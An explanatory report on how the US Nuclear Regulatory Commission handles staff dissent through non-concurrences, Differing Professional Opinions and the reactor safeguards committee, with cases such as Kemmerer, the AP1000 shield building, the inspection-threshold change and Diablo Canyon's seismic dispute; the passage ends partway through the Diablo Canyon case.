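# Dissent channels at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the letters of its reactor safeguards committee

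## How the US nuclear regulator licenses reactors and where disagreement enters

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian reactors. Its engineers sometimes disagree with their managers, or with each other, about whether a reactor is safe enough, and the agency gives them two formal ways to object in writing. An employee who helped write or review a draft can file a non-concurrence before the agency issues the document. Once the agency has adopted a position, an employee or contractor can challenge it with a Differing Professional Opinion (DPO), which a panel reviews. Both are part of the NRC's Differing Views Program, which also includes an open-door policy for talking to managers. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a part-time body of outside experts, advises the heads of the agency through published letters.

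The committee predates the NRC and first advised the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AEC handled both roles in 1956, when it was considering Fermi 1, a sodium-cooled reactor about 30 miles from Detroit. The AEC's chairman told Congress that he had already agreed to appear at the groundbreaking, although the safety review was still under way. The committee found too little information to conclude that the reactor could operate safely, but the AEC granted the construction permit anyway. Congress separated the two roles in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, which gave safety to the new NRC and promotion to a forerunner of the Department of Energy (DOE).

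### Who decides, and by what standard

Up to five commissioners head the agency. Together they are called "the Commission", a term that excludes the staff, who work in offices under the Executive Director for Operations (EDO). *NRC Reorganization Aligns Staff to Changes in Commission's Strategic Direction*, an account of the 2026 restructuring by the law firm Morgan Lewis, lists three offices that Congress created by statute: Nuclear Reactor Regulation, Nuclear Material Safety and Safeguards, and Nuclear Regulatory Research. The restructuring added an Office of Advanced Reactors, which reviews new designs, and an Office of the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector, which supervises the four regional offices that inspect reactors.

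A regional inspector and a design reviewer at headquarters answer to different managers, and the first manager they share is the Executive Director for Operations (EDO). The EDO also decides most appeals in staff dissent cases.

They all apply the legal standard of "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of public health and safety. Congress repeated that phrase in the 2024 ADVANCE Act, which the NRC discusses in its report *Mission Alignment* (2025). In the same act, Congress told the agency to license efficiently and not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily. The standard is not numerical. In practice the staff mostly work from the regulations, and they treat an applicant's compliance with every applicable rule and acceptance criterion as support for a finding of safety. This method is weakest on new designs, because many of the rules were written for reactors cooled by ordinary water.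 Reviewers then have to judge whether an unfamiliar analysis gives reasonable assurance, and competent reviewers can disagree.

### One application, from filing to permit

Kemmerer Unit 1 in Wyoming is a recent example of the whole path. TerraPower, a company backed by Bill Gates, wants to build a 345-megawatt sodium-cooled reactor there. It chose the older two-step route, in which the NRC first grants a construction permit and later considers a separate operating licence. Another route combines the two. The dates below come mainly from the NRC's *Staff's Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing* (2025), in which the staff recommended the permit, and its *Memorandum and Order* (2026), in which the Commission authorised it.

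| Step | Kemmerer Unit 1 | Who acts or signs | Where disagreement can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Filed 28 March 2024, accepted 21 May | TerraPower files, staff accept | Outsiders can ask for a contested hearing |
| Staff questions | May 2024 to November 2025 | Technical reviewers and project managers | Reviewers press the applicant and argue with each other |
| Safety evaluation | Completed November 2025 | Reviewers and their managers | Non-concurrence, before issue |
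| Committee review | Meetings in October and November 2025, letter on 16 November | ACRS chairman, for the committee | The letter report, and members' added comments |
| Recommendation | 18 December 2025 | Project managers up to the EDO | Non-concurrence, before issue |
| Hearing | Questions 12 January 2026, last answers 26 January | The Commission | Commissioners can find the staff's review inadequate |
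| Decision | Order 4 March 2026, permit 9 March | The Commission authorises, staff issue | DPO, against the position the agency has now adopted |

The long middle stage of the process consists of discussions between the staff and the company. Where TerraPower's Kemmerer application was incomplete, the staff held an audit, questioning the company's engineers in meetings and in writing. TerraPower had not finished its analysis of earthquake risk, so reviewers examined how it classified equipment for earthquakes and estimated the radiation doses if several things failed at once. In response, the company revised the application, changing its classification process and its treatment of pipes containing sodium.

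The staff set out their conclusions in a safety evaluation. Every responsible reviewer and manager signs off on a draft before the agency issues it, a step the NRC calls concurrence. The last page of the Kemmerer recommendation, for example, lists twelve names. A licensing assistant signed in October. The project managers, an editor and the branch chiefs signed on 15 December, a lawyer and two division directors on the 16th, the director of Nuclear Reactor Regulation on the 17th and the EDO on the 18th. The paper summarised well over a year of work, so this pace does not in itself indicate haste. Still, an employee who first saw a problem in the final text would have had about three days to object before the EDO signed it.

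Disagreement also depends on who is asked to concur, because the agency's lawyers can't withhold concurrence from a chapter they never see. To save time, the NRC staff sent the lawyers only the parts of the Kemmerer review that seemed to carry the most legal risk. Some chapters got a lighter check for "no legal objection", and others went out with no legal review. The staff say this did not compromise safety, and they plan to keep doing it.

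The Atomic Energy Act requires the reactor safeguards committee to report on applications for construction permits. Its letter goes to the NRC chairman, not to the staff managers whose work it has examined. The committee supported the Kemmerer permit and named matters that would need special attention before the plant could operate, including sodium fires, the passive cooling system and the response to sudden changes in reactivity.

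The commissioners then held a hearing, although no outsider had petitioned to intervene, because the Atomic Energy Act requires one for every construction permit. They sent nine written questions to the staff and the company. In one, they asked whether existing fire codes were suitable for sodium, which burns in air and reacts with water and concrete. The staff and the company both replied that the codes were good enough for a construction permit.

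The commissioners asked whether the staff's findings were "reasonably supported in logic and fact" rather than reviewing the design again themselves. By their own precedent, they do not second-guess technical findings unless the review is incomplete or the explanation inadequate, so the written record matters a great deal. If a reviewer lost an argument lower in the organization and nobody wrote it up, the commissioners would have had little reason to ask about it.

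Later applicants will not go through the same final check. According to Morgan Lewis's *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing*, the Commission decided in 2026 that it no longer needed to formally confirm the staff's review. It assigned the mandatory hearing to the Executive Director for Operations and made it a public meeting, held about 30 days after the staff accept an application. Members of the public, who could not take part in the old hearing, can speak for up to five minutes each. The staff will not have completed a safety evaluation by then, so the hearing cannot examine it. This makes the committee's letter and the staff's own dissent procedures more important.

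Contested hearings remain separate. A licensing board granted a local environmental group a hearing on Long Mott, a four-unit plant proposed in Texas. The applicant appealed to the Commission, which ruled on the appeal in another *Memorandum and Order* (2026).

### Executive Order 14300 and the agency's independence

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on 23 May 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), requires the NRC to make a final decision within 18 months on any application to build and operate a new reactor, and within one year on any application to keep an existing reactor running. The time limit runs from the first required step and should stop only for failures by the applicant. If the NRC runs late, caps limit the hourly fees it can recover. The order also requires the agency to rewrite its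 regulations wholesale, with final rules due by 23 November 2026, and to reduce the role of the reactor safeguards committee. Longstreth and colleagues counted more than 25 NRC rulemakings under way by July 2026. The agency had also just proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, according to Patel's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026). The first major change to reactor rules under the order became final only in October, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). It lets applicants use test data from government demonstration reactors.

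The Kemmerer review, which the order did not cover, suggests how tight 18 months is. The staff finished it nine months ahead of their own schedule, but the permit still came more than 23 months after the filing, and it covers only construction.

The government justifies the order first by pointing to the decline in reactor building. By the order's figures, the United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that it later completed, but only two of those the NRC has authorised since have entered commercial operation. Trump blames the agency, saying it bills by the hour and guards against "the most remote risks" without considering the harm its caution does. The White House also told ProPublica that the president can fire NRC commissioners like any other presidential appointees.

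Critics dispute both points. Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, told Camacho (2026), in *How the NRC lost its independence*, that the order amounts to an experiment to test the theory that overregulation held nuclear power back. Safety advocates instead blame cheap natural gas and a lack of financing. On independence, critics cite several events. Trump fired Commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025, the first such firing in the agency's history. The White House now reviews the NRC's significant draft rules before the public sees them, and the president settles any disagreement. A DOE lawyer, Seth Cohen, sits on a steering committee with the EDO and the NRC's general counsel. ProPublica reviewed records of a 2025 meeting at which Cohen told DOE officials to assume that the NRC would do "whatever we tell the NRC to do".

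The evidence of outside control is much stronger for rules than for individual licences. White House review of rules is official policy, but the evidence on licences comes mostly from unnamed sources, who conflict. Three current officials told Camacho that the NRC makes major decisions only with the consent of DOE or the White House. Two DOE officials said that the administration's representative inside the agency had never told commissioners how to vote on a specific item. Longstreth and colleagues are among the critics, but they want faster licensing, support a narrower role for the committee and cite Kemmerer as progress. They also argue that the NRC must remain visibly independent if the public is to trust its approvals.

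One NRC official told ProPublica that colleagues now "think twice" before raising something the industry or the White House would dislike. In November 2025 the agency told Congress in *Mission Alignment* that it was streamlining its processes for managing differing views.

### Surfaced and resolved

A dissent procedure can fail because the objection never reaches anyone with the power to act on it, or because it reaches them and nobody answers it adequately. An objection has *surfaced* if it reached a decision-maker in writing. It is *resolved* if it got a reasoned answer that dealt with its technical substance, whether or not it prevailed. For example, a panel can resolve a reviewer's objection by going through the calculation and explaining where it is wrong.

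The committee's doubts about Fermi 1 reached the AEC before it granted the permit. The permit did not resolve them, because approving the reactor did not supply the missing information.

Deferral is harder to classify, and the two-step route allows a lot of it. A construction permit approves the safety of a design feature only if the applicant asks for that, and TerraPower did not. One of the largest uncertainties at Kemmerer is what happens if liquid sodium meets molten salt in the heat exchangers that connect the reactor to its energy storage. The staff and the committee both raised this in writing. The company promised further research, and the staff proposed a permit condition requiring yearly reports on it. That is a reasoned answer to whether construction can begin, but when the company applies for an operating licence, the staff will still have to judge whether the heat exchangers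 will be safe.

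## Objecting before a document is signed: the non-concurrence process

Once an employee files a non-concurrence, managers have to deal with the objection, in nearly every case before the agency issues the document. The rules, in Management Directive 10.158, began as an interim policy in 2006, which the NRC (2014) replaced with a final version more than seven years later. The steps below follow the next version (NRC, 2020), which applied until the agency revised the Differing Views Program in March 2026. *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes that revision.

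### Who can file, and when

The directive treats a formal filing as a last resort. Except in unusual circumstances, employees must raise a disagreement with their supervisor before they can file. They must also wait until the draft goes out for concurrence.

Almost any NRC employee, including administrative staff, can file a non-concurrence, but only about a document they wrote, contributed to, were told to review or have to sign off on. Contractors, commissioners and members of the reactor safeguards committee cannot file one. NRC lawyers can, except on matters they are litigating for the agency. The process excludes some subjects, such as individual personnel decisions, union bargaining and allegations of misconduct.

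The required link to the document is the most important of these limits. An expert in another division who spots a mistake in a draft has no automatic right to file. That expert can ask a manager for permission, or the official due to sign the document can invite an objection, but both routes depend on management's consent.

### From the form to a decision

The employee tells their supervisor and the signing official, and normally has five business days to submit NRC Form 757. In Section A they give their reasons, the likely effect on the agency's mission and what they would do instead. They also choose whether they want a written evaluation and whether managers should consider making the form public. Under the directive, they should be succinct and avoid naming people, but the completed form for a non-concurrence by Bhatt, Nolan and Patton (2025), two senior nuclear engineers and a branch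 chief, runs to 31 pages.

The manager of the Differing Views Program checks that the employee is eligible and may try to settle the matter quickly, usually by arranging a meeting between the employee and the decision-maker. If they agree on a way forward, the employee can withdraw the filing. If the manager rejects the filing, the employee gets written reasons and can appeal to the director of the Office of Enforcement, which runs the programme.

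The employee's supervisor comments in Section B. A supervisor who agrees with the objection can use that section to non-concur as well.

A senior executive called the approver then takes charge. This is normally the manager one level above the official who will sign the document. The approver appoints a coordinator or does that job too. The coordinator writes a summary of the issues, and the employee corrects it until both accept it. This makes it harder for managers to answer a weaker version of the objection. The agreed summary also fixes the scope, because any new issue has to go through informal discussion or a new filing. The coordinator then writes the agency's evaluation in Section C of the form, with enough detail for an independent reader to follow the reasoning. The approver can ask for changes to the evaluation or the document, and signs the form when satisfied.

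Nobody in this chain has to be independent of the document. Before 2020, the official who signed it usually ruled on the objection as well. The 2020 directive moved the ruling up one level but kept it in the same line of management. Papers signed by the EDO are an exception, because the approver is normally the director of the lead office, which produced the paper, and that director ranks below the EDO. The EDO then reviews the form and can send everything back. The EDO can also appoint a deputy as approver from the start.

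A document usually isn't signed until the non-concurrence process is over. The directive sets no time limit for the process, which is meant to fit into the document's normal schedule, but managers are supposed to extend the schedule if necessary and not blame the employee for the delay. Colleagues can keep reviewing the draft during the process. In rare cases the official can sign the document early, after coordinating with the director of the Office of Enforcement. Otherwise the official has to wait for the non-concurrence approver to sign. A non-concurrence can delay a document but cannot block it, and an employee who loses still has to do any work assigned to them under the decision. They can raise the same issue again as a DPO once the document has been issued.

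If the employee did not request a written evaluation, managers do not have to write one. The supervisor and the approver still sign the form to confirm that they considered the objection, but the record may not show whether anybody resolved it.

### Where the objection goes next

The completed form goes back to everyone on the concurrence list, and colleagues who have already signed off can change their minds. If the document is going to the Executive Director for Operations or the Commission, the form must be enclosed. The official who signs the document decides whether to also mention the objection in the text. Employees can discuss a pending non-concurrence at meetings of the reactor safeguards committee, including public ones, if they coordinate with their managers.

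Managers decide whether to make a non-concurrence form public, and they consider releasing it only if the employee asks and the process is over. Completed forms that are not released publicly are normally open to NRC staff, and outsiders can request them under the Freedom of Information Act. If a form is public and the NRC has sought public comment on the document, the Federal Register notice must cite the form.

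An employee also has the right to ask to be left off the concurrence list. This is much less trouble than filing a non-concurrence, and the directive does not count it as one. The employee's name comes off the official copy. The supervisor must tell the signing official and the other reviewers about the disagreement and check that the remaining reviewers still cover the subject, but nobody has to answer the disagreement in writing. Managers may not remove an employee from the list to stop them from filing.

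| What the employee does | Written answer from managers | What the signed document shows | Who can read the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-concurs and asks for an evaluation | Required | A non-concurrence | NRC staff, and the public if the employee asks and managers agree |
| Non-concurs without asking for one | Optional | A non-concurrence | Normally NRC staff only |
| Files, then concurs after changes or discussion | Required if the employee still wants one | An ordinary concurrence | As above, because the agency keeps the form |
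| Files, then stops the process | Optional | No sign of the objection | NRC staff only |
| Asks to be left off the list | None | No sign of the employee | Nobody, because there is no form |

As the table shows, an employee may have disagreed with a document even if its sign-off page records no objection. Managers may have fixed the problem, or the employee may have given up or left the sign-off list.

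NRC's *Non-Concurrence Process*, a completed form, records a small dispute from 2013 that shows how much can depend on the schedule. Three senior project managers had worked on an assessment of the Department of Energy's (DOE) plans for a gas-cooled reactor, and had already concurred when they decided the assessment needed three more paragraphs. DOE had cited a Commission goal that the chance of core damage in ordinary water-cooled reactors should be below one in 10,000 per year. The managers thought DOE had misread the goal, because the figure covers all accidents combined, so each one must be much less likely. They also thought the goal had little relevance to a gas-cooled design, and worried that later NRC readers would assume otherwise.

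Their division director refused, saying that the assessment already made the staff's position clear. Their supervisor agreed in Section B that the change was not worth a delay. Unrelated revisions then delayed the document anyway. Managers concluded that the main reason for refusing no longer applied, accepted two of the paragraphs as written and adapted the third. One of the three employees then concurred, while the other two continued to non-concur.

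### What the Inspector General found in 2010

The NRC's Office of the Inspector General, which audits and investigates the agency from within, examined the process in its *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* (2010), while the interim policy was still in effect. The auditors tried to interview everyone who had filed or handled a non-concurrence. They reached 43 people: 17 employees who had filed, 14 managers who had coordinated the response and 12 officials who had signed the documents. They also searched the agency's records for completed forms and compared filers' performance appraisals from before and after they filed.

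The auditors called the process valuable and said it generally worked as intended, but they found that 30 of the 43 people using it misunderstood their own rights or duties. Some filers did not know they could ask to leave the concurrence list, and some managers coordinating a response had filled in the employee's form themselves. Thirty-two people, some of them among those 30, thought the instructions for dealing with an objection were incomplete.

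Filers and signing officials differed about what the process was for. Some filers thought it had succeeded if managers had considered their view, while some signing officials thought it was enough for the employee to have raised the view, whether or not anyone resolved the objection. The auditors concluded that 22 of the 43 people misunderstood the purpose of the process, including 8 of the 12 signing officials.

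Record-keeping was also poor. The Office of Enforcement did not track the forms, and its managers often learned of a case only if someone involved told them. The auditors found 20 forms from March 2007 to March 2010 and thought there might be more. Only seven of the 20 were filed under the required template. The whole Differing Views Program had a budget of $3,000 for fiscal year 2010, plus one and a half staff positions shared between non-concurrences and DPOs.

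Some filers also believed filing had hurt their appraisals. The auditors found three cases in which an employee's rating fell in the period after filing, but they found nothing in the appraisals that linked the lower rating to the filing.

The report made eight recommendations to the EDO, including explaining management's expectations, giving detailed guidance on how to answer an objection and how long to take, offering training on demand, tracking every form, and reviewing the process regularly. The auditors also wanted a final directive by the end of 2011, a year and a half sooner than the agency planned. The EDO broadly agreed, but the directive was not final until March 2014. The directive gave every case a tracking number and defined a programme manager's job.

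These interviews covered most of the known participants, so they are good evidence of confusion. They are weaker evidence of how well the NRC resolved objections. The auditors first planned to study that question, but they broadened their aim during the work and did not judge whether the technical answers were sound. They also did not interview people who disagreed with a document but decided not to file.

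### The AP1000 shield building

A month after the audit, a structural engineer named John Ma used the process to object to a reactor design that utilities were already preparing to build. The design, Westinghouse's AP1000, has a steel containment vessel inside a separate shield building, which has to withstand earthquakes, protect the vessel from storms and aircraft, and hold up a large tank of cooling water. In 2009 the NRC had told Westinghouse that the company had not shown the building was strong enough. Westinghouse then revised the design and tested sections of the wall.

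Much of the wall consists of modules in which steel bars tie together two steel plates with concrete between them. The bars are closer together in some modules than in others. In tests, a module with widely spaced bars failed suddenly, with little deformation beforehand. Ma argued that the NRC should not accept a module that behaved like this. A brittle wall can absorb much less energy than one that bends before it breaks, and can pass much less of the load to the sections around it. Ma feared that a severe earthquake or an aircraft impact could shatter such a wall.

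Managers did not dispute the test result but replied that Westinghouse would use the brittle modules only where the calculated loads were well below their strength, and would put the tougher ones near connections and in other highly stressed areas. The reactor safeguards committee considered Ma's objection and still supported the design in December 2010. The Commission approved it a year later, and two AP1000s now operate at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

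Ma raised his objection well before the final decision, and managers resolved it by explaining why they rejected his technical argument. But their explanation relied on the calculated loads, and a wall that bends offers some protection if those calculations are wrong. The test could not settle how much of that protection a building needs, which is partly a matter of engineering judgment.

### Which inspection findings count as "more than minor"

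A more recent objection concerned how the NRC inspects operating reactors. When an inspector finds that a plant has broken a requirement or fallen short of a standard, and that the company could have foreseen and prevented it, the NRC decides whether the problem is "more than minor". If so, the inspector documents it as a finding and the agency grades it green, white, yellow or red, in rising order of significance. The company must still correct a minor problem, but it does not become a finding.

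In NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), the staff asked the Commission to raise this threshold. Inspectors had been asking whether a problem could reasonably be seen as a precursor to a significant event, or could lead to something worse. Under the proposed test, most problems would need to have had an actual impact. A mistake that shut down the reactor unexpectedly would count, but one that only made a future shutdown more likely would not. Losing some of a safety system's margin would usually be minor if the system could still do its job.

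The staff had a reasonable case for a clearer test. Inspectors in different regions had applied the old one differently. Training in 2015 had narrowed the gap, but the staff expected the effect to fade as inspectors left. They also argued that green findings were confusing to the public, because the same colour could mean a harmless calculation error or safety equipment that did not work.

At the same time, they proposed cutting annual inspection hours at a typical site by 38 percent, from 2,018 to 1,245. The cuts would end regular visits by a team that checks whether a company finds and fixes its own problems, though the staff could still send such a team if they saw signs of trouble.

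In October 2025, Region III, one of the NRC's four regional offices, non-concurred. The form is not public, but *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* describes a "staff differing view" on the proposal. The NRC's oversight is graduated, so that small problems draw attention before they become large ones. According to the differing view, raising the threshold and ending the team inspection together would be a major departure from that approach, and the agency could miss problems until they had caused something more serious. Crowell explained that the two changes interact because an unknown share of the problems that inspectors used to report would now appear only in the company's own corrective action records, and the team inspection was what checked how well companies used those records.

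The paper that went to the Commission is about 30 pages long. The staff wrote in its summary that they had considered an alternative view on the screening process, and in another sentence referred to a non-public enclosure with the non-concurrence and the decision-maker's response. This met the directive's requirements, and the commissioners received the full objection. But a member of the public reading the paper would learn only that somebody had disagreed about screening. The staff listed disadvantages of the new threshold, but these were mostly the work of rewriting guidance and how the change might look to inspectors and outsiders. They listed the risk of spotting declining performance late under the cuts to inspections, which made the combined effect easier to miss.

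The staff gave a fuller answer in another enclosure, NRC's *Summary of the Staff's Evaluation of the Proposed More-than-Minor (MTM) Screening Criteria*. There they acknowledged that a strict test of actual impact could make it harder to track repeated failures and lost safety margins. They said that "diverse perspectives" had led them to soften the proposal in several ways:

- All inoperable safety equipment would count as more than minor, even if it had not failed when needed.
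- With agreement from headquarters, inspectors could still document new kinds of problems, recurring ones and large losses of margin.
- Inspection reports could list important corrective action records, so that later inspectors could check whether the company had fixed the problem.

These changes are directly relevant to the objection, but the staff did not say who prompted them, so they may have come from earlier discussions rather than from the non-concurrence.

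The staff argued that enough other checks would remain despite the combined effect. They pointed to an annual engineering inspection, inspectors stationed at every plant, continued coverage of every inspection area, and more time to follow up on selected problems.

On 25 March 2026, in NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the Commission approved the new threshold but refused to abolish the team inspection. A smaller team will visit every three years and look only at the company's corrective action programme. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* reports that the team will shrink from four inspectors to two. The Commission also ordered an assessment of the cumulative effects of this and other regulatory changes, due within 24 months of the final reactor rules under Executive Order 14300.

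Keeping the team inspection met part of the objection, but it is not clear that the objection caused that decision. Crowell cited the differing view and supported keeping the inspection, but he credited two other commissioners, David Wright and Douglas Weaver, with the proposal. Weaver did not mention the non-concurrence in *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014*. He argued that checking whether companies correct their problems is a basic goal of inspection.

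The Commission also weakened one of the staff's answers by changing the annual engineering inspection to one every three years. The staff had given the annual inspection as their first reason for thinking oversight would remain strong, and Crowell had called an annual engineering check essential. According to Morgan Lewis, the change came from Chairman Ho Nieh, who thought other inspections could cover engineering work as needed.

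The Division of Reactor Oversight at NRC headquarters drafted the new threshold, which took effect on 18 May. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), NRC staff who disagree about how to screen a problem now have to take it to a review board, and the division's director approves the result.

The EDO and the commissioners had the non-concurrence in writing before they decided, but the public record shows only a partial resolution. The staff addressed part of the objection by adding exceptions to the threshold, and the Commission kept a reduced version of the team inspection. But when the staff argued publicly that the remaining checks would be enough, they assumed an engineering inspection every year. Neither they nor the Commission has publicly explained why the checks would still be enough with one every three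 years.

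## Challenging a settled position: the Differing Professional Opinion

An employee who still disagrees with a document after a manager signs it, or who only then notices a problem, can file a DPO. Unlike a non-concurrence, it requires no connection to the document, so an expert in another division can file one. The rules are in Management Directive 10.159 and its handbook. The steps below follow the version in NRC (2023), which predates the March 2026 revision of the Differing Views Program.

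### What employees can challenge

A position counts as settled once it appears in a signed and dated memo, letter, paper or other official record. It can be technical, legal, policy-related, or administrative if it bears on the agency's mission. Employees and contractors can file a Differing Professional Opinion, but commissioners and staff on limited appointments in confidential or policy-making jobs cannot. NRC lawyers face the same limit as they do for non-concurrences.

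The handbook also excludes:

- anonymous filings, which may go to the NRC's allegations programme or the Inspector General instead
- matters that the staff are still reviewing
- matters that the Commission is reviewing
- issues the same person has already raised as a DPO, unless there is significant new information
- the personnel, union and misconduct matters that the non-concurrence process also excludes
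- matters outside the NRC's jurisdiction

Employees who want confidentiality can give an unsigned DPO to a manager who agrees to file it and relay messages. The manager knows who they are, so the filing is not anonymous.

The exclusion for matters before the Commission leaves a gap. Employees can no longer non-concur once the EDO signs a paper recommending something to the commissioners, and the rules, read literally, then bar a DPO until the commissioners have decided. An employee who finds an error in between would have to rely on the open-door policy or an informal conversation. The rules reduce this problem a little, because the DPO form includes a question about whether the issue may affect a pending Commission decision, and the manager of the Differing Views Program is supposed to alert the commissioners if it does.

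### From the form to the panel

The filer uses NRC Form 680 to identify the agency's position and explain their view, why the difference matters for safety or security, what could happen if the agency does not change course, and what it could do instead. They rate the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity as high, medium or low. They name the expertise a reviewer would need and can list possible panel members in order of preference. They also state whom they have already discussed the disagreement with, and roughly when.

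The programme manager and the director of the Office of Enforcement screen the filing against the exclusions and decide which office should answer it. They can consult the "Tiger Team", a list of specialists from across the agency who can assess an issue quickly. These specialists may advise on whether the filing repeats an old issue, whether another process would suit it better, and who should sit on a panel. The Office of Enforcement only has to make "reasonable efforts" to avoid using people who helped to form the contested position. That is a weak safeguard, because the specialists' advice can affect whether the DPO gets a panel.

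As with a non-concurrence, the programme manager may first try to settle the matter through "rapid resolution", the handbook's term for a meeting between the filer and the official who would decide the DPO. If that works, managers write down the solution and the filer withdraws the DPO. An official who completely agrees with the filer can skip the panel.

The published DPO files underrepresent disputes that end within a few weeks because the employee persuades the right director and withdraws the DPO. The NRC keeps the file of a withdrawn DPO for internal use only and does not post it even on the programme's internal website.

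If the DPO goes ahead, the programme manager sets up a panel together with the filer, the director of the Office of Enforcement and the official who will decide the case. The panel normally has three members, including one from the filer's list if the filer provided a list. The chair is a senior executive or senior-level adviser, normally from an office other than the one answering the DPO, and can never be the filer's supervisor or that supervisor's manager. No panel member should have authority over the filer and, "to the extent possible", none should have worked on the contested position. The EDO must approve any departure from these rules.

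The panel meets the filer and, as in a non-concurrence, they agree on a short summary of the issues, which sets the scope of its review. The panel can go ahead if the filer does not reply within ten business days. It can take up a new issue only if the deciding official and the director of the Office of Enforcement both approve.

Within that scope, the panel largely decides how to investigate. It can read records, interview people and ask for help from other offices or from outside experts such as the national laboratories. It can also ask for the reactor safeguards committee's view. The filer's qualifications and motives are not supposed to affect the review.

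### Decision, appeal and follow-up

The panel sends its nonbinding conclusions and recommendations to the deciding official, with a copy to the filer. That official is normally the director of the office that produced the contested document, or the regional administrator if it came from a region. Since 2023, either has been able to delegate the decision to a deputy. The goal is to issue the decision, with reasons, within 135 business days of filing.

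An employee who loses has 15 business days to appeal, but contractors cannot appeal. The EDO decides the appeal unless the dispute arose in an office that reports directly to the commissioners, in which case the Commission decides it. The official who made the first decision submits a written response to the appeal. The EDO can choose how to review the case, does not have to appoint a second panel, and can ask members of the first one for help. The decision on the appeal is final.

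The deciding official can order follow-up work even when rejecting the filer's main argument. The official sets out the tasks in a separate memo, and the office director or regional administrator sets deadlines and updates the filer on progress. If the work belongs to another office, that office has to agree to it.

When the case closes, the filer says whether they want the file published and whether to remove their name. Management makes the final choice, and the official who decided the DPO decides which parts to release. The NRC posts closed files on its internal website whether or not they are public, and keeps them for 30 years. If a DPO concerns a document on its way to the Commission, the staff must enclose the file with it, as they would a non-concurrence form.

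Filing a DPO does not suspend the decision it challenges, whereas a non-concurrence normally holds up the signature. The handbook has no procedure for a stay, and filers must still carry out work they disagree with. If a filing seems to raise an immediate danger, managers and the Commission are supposed to act "as appropriate", which leaves the response to their judgment. An automatic stay would let any one employee block a licence or close a plant by filing a DPO, but without one, a reactor can run for months with a real problem before the agency confirms it.

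### How independent the process is

The NRC has made the panel more independent over time. Under NRC (2004), the version that applied to both cases below, the director whose office had to answer the DPO appointed the panel and could send its report back with comments for revision. NRC (2015) gave the programme manager the lead in setting up the panel. Under the 2023 rules, a director who finds a report unclear or incomplete can ask for an addendum, but only in writing and with a copy to the filer.

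The decision has stayed with the office whose position is in dispute because its director understands the subject, has the power to change the position and will have to deal with the consequences. But the director may also have approved that position personally, and reversing it could mean admitting a mistake to a company that relied on it. The panel cannot dictate the decision, but it can make a bad one harder to defend, because its report goes to the filer and into the permanent file.

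The appeal is the first ruling made by someone outside that office, but that person, the EDO, supervises the office's director and may rely on the same panel. Nobody outside the NRC has a vote at any stage.

### Diablo Canyon and the safe shutdown earthquake

Diablo Canyon is a two-reactor plant on the California coast, owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E). Michael Peck was the NRC's lead inspector there for five years. In July 2013, after moving to a job training NRC staff, he filed a DPO arguing that the plant no longer met the terms of its licence and should shut down until it did.

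The dispute began with the plant's unusual earthquake rules. Each US reactor has a "safe shutdown earthquake", the strongest shaking after which important equipment must still be able to shut down the reactor, cool it and contain its radioactivity. At Diablo Canyon, this earthquake has a peak ground acceleration of 0.4 g, or 40 percent of the acceleration due to gravity. During construction, oil company geoscientists discovered the Hosgri fault a few miles offshore. The NRC wanted to count it towards the safe shutdown earthquake, but PG&E disagreed. They compromised on a separate evaluation of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake on the fault, using different assumptions.

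In 2008 the US Geological Survey discovered another fault, the Shoreline, close to the plant. PG&E re-examined the local geology and reported to the NRC in 2011. Peck took his figures from that work. The estimated peak acceleration was 0.62 g for the Shoreline fault, 0.60 g for the Los Osos and 0.68 g for the San Luis Bay. All three were at least 1.5 times the value for the safe shutdown earthquake.

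NRC staff replied that this shaking was still within the levels in the Hosgri evaluation and in a later PG&E study called the Long Term Seismic Program, so the plant had already passed a harder test. Peck answered that the Hosgri test used a stronger earthquake but was easier in other ways. He had set out the differences in a February 2011 paper, which the NRC later released in its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) / Privacy Act (PA) Request*.

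| Design earthquake | Size | Damping assumed for welded steel | Damping assumed for vital piping | Loads combined for the reactor coolant system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating basis | 0.2 g | 1% | 0.5% | Weight, pressure, heat |
| Safe shutdown | 0.4 g | 1% | 0.5% | Weight, pressure, a broken coolant pipe |
| Hosgri | Magnitude 7.5 | 4% | 3% | Weight, pressure |

Damping measures how quickly a structure loses the energy of shaking. The more damping engineers assume, the less movement they calculate. Peck gave the example of a component that naturally vibrates 3.3 times a second, in an earthquake with a peak of 1 g. Raising the assumed damping from 0.5 percent to 10 percent lowers its calculated speed from about 125 inches per second to about 55. The Hosgri evaluation also left out the load from a broken coolant pipe. A component could therefore pass the Hosgri test and fail the safe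 shutdown test, even with the same ground motion. An earlier NRC inspection had found very little margin in some parts of the reactor coolant system, and Peck thought the new figures would probably push them over the limits in the engineering code.

Peck drew two conclusions in his *Differing Professional Opinion*. The first was that PG&E would need a licence amendment to add the Shoreline fault to its safety analysis. The staff wanted PG&E to add it as another case under the Hosgri evaluation, but Peck argued that the NRC had approved that method only for the Hosgri fault.

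Peck also argued that PG&E had never shown that key equipment was "operable", meaning able to perform its safety functions under the conditions in the licence, because the company had compared the new shaking only with the Hosgri and Long Term Seismic Program levels. A plant's technical specifications require this equipment to be operable. If it is not, the company has a limited time to act and may have to shut down. Peck wanted the reactors to stay shut until PG&E did the analysis or the NRC granted an exemption. He also warned that other companies could use the staff's reasoning to excuse other departures from their safety analyses.

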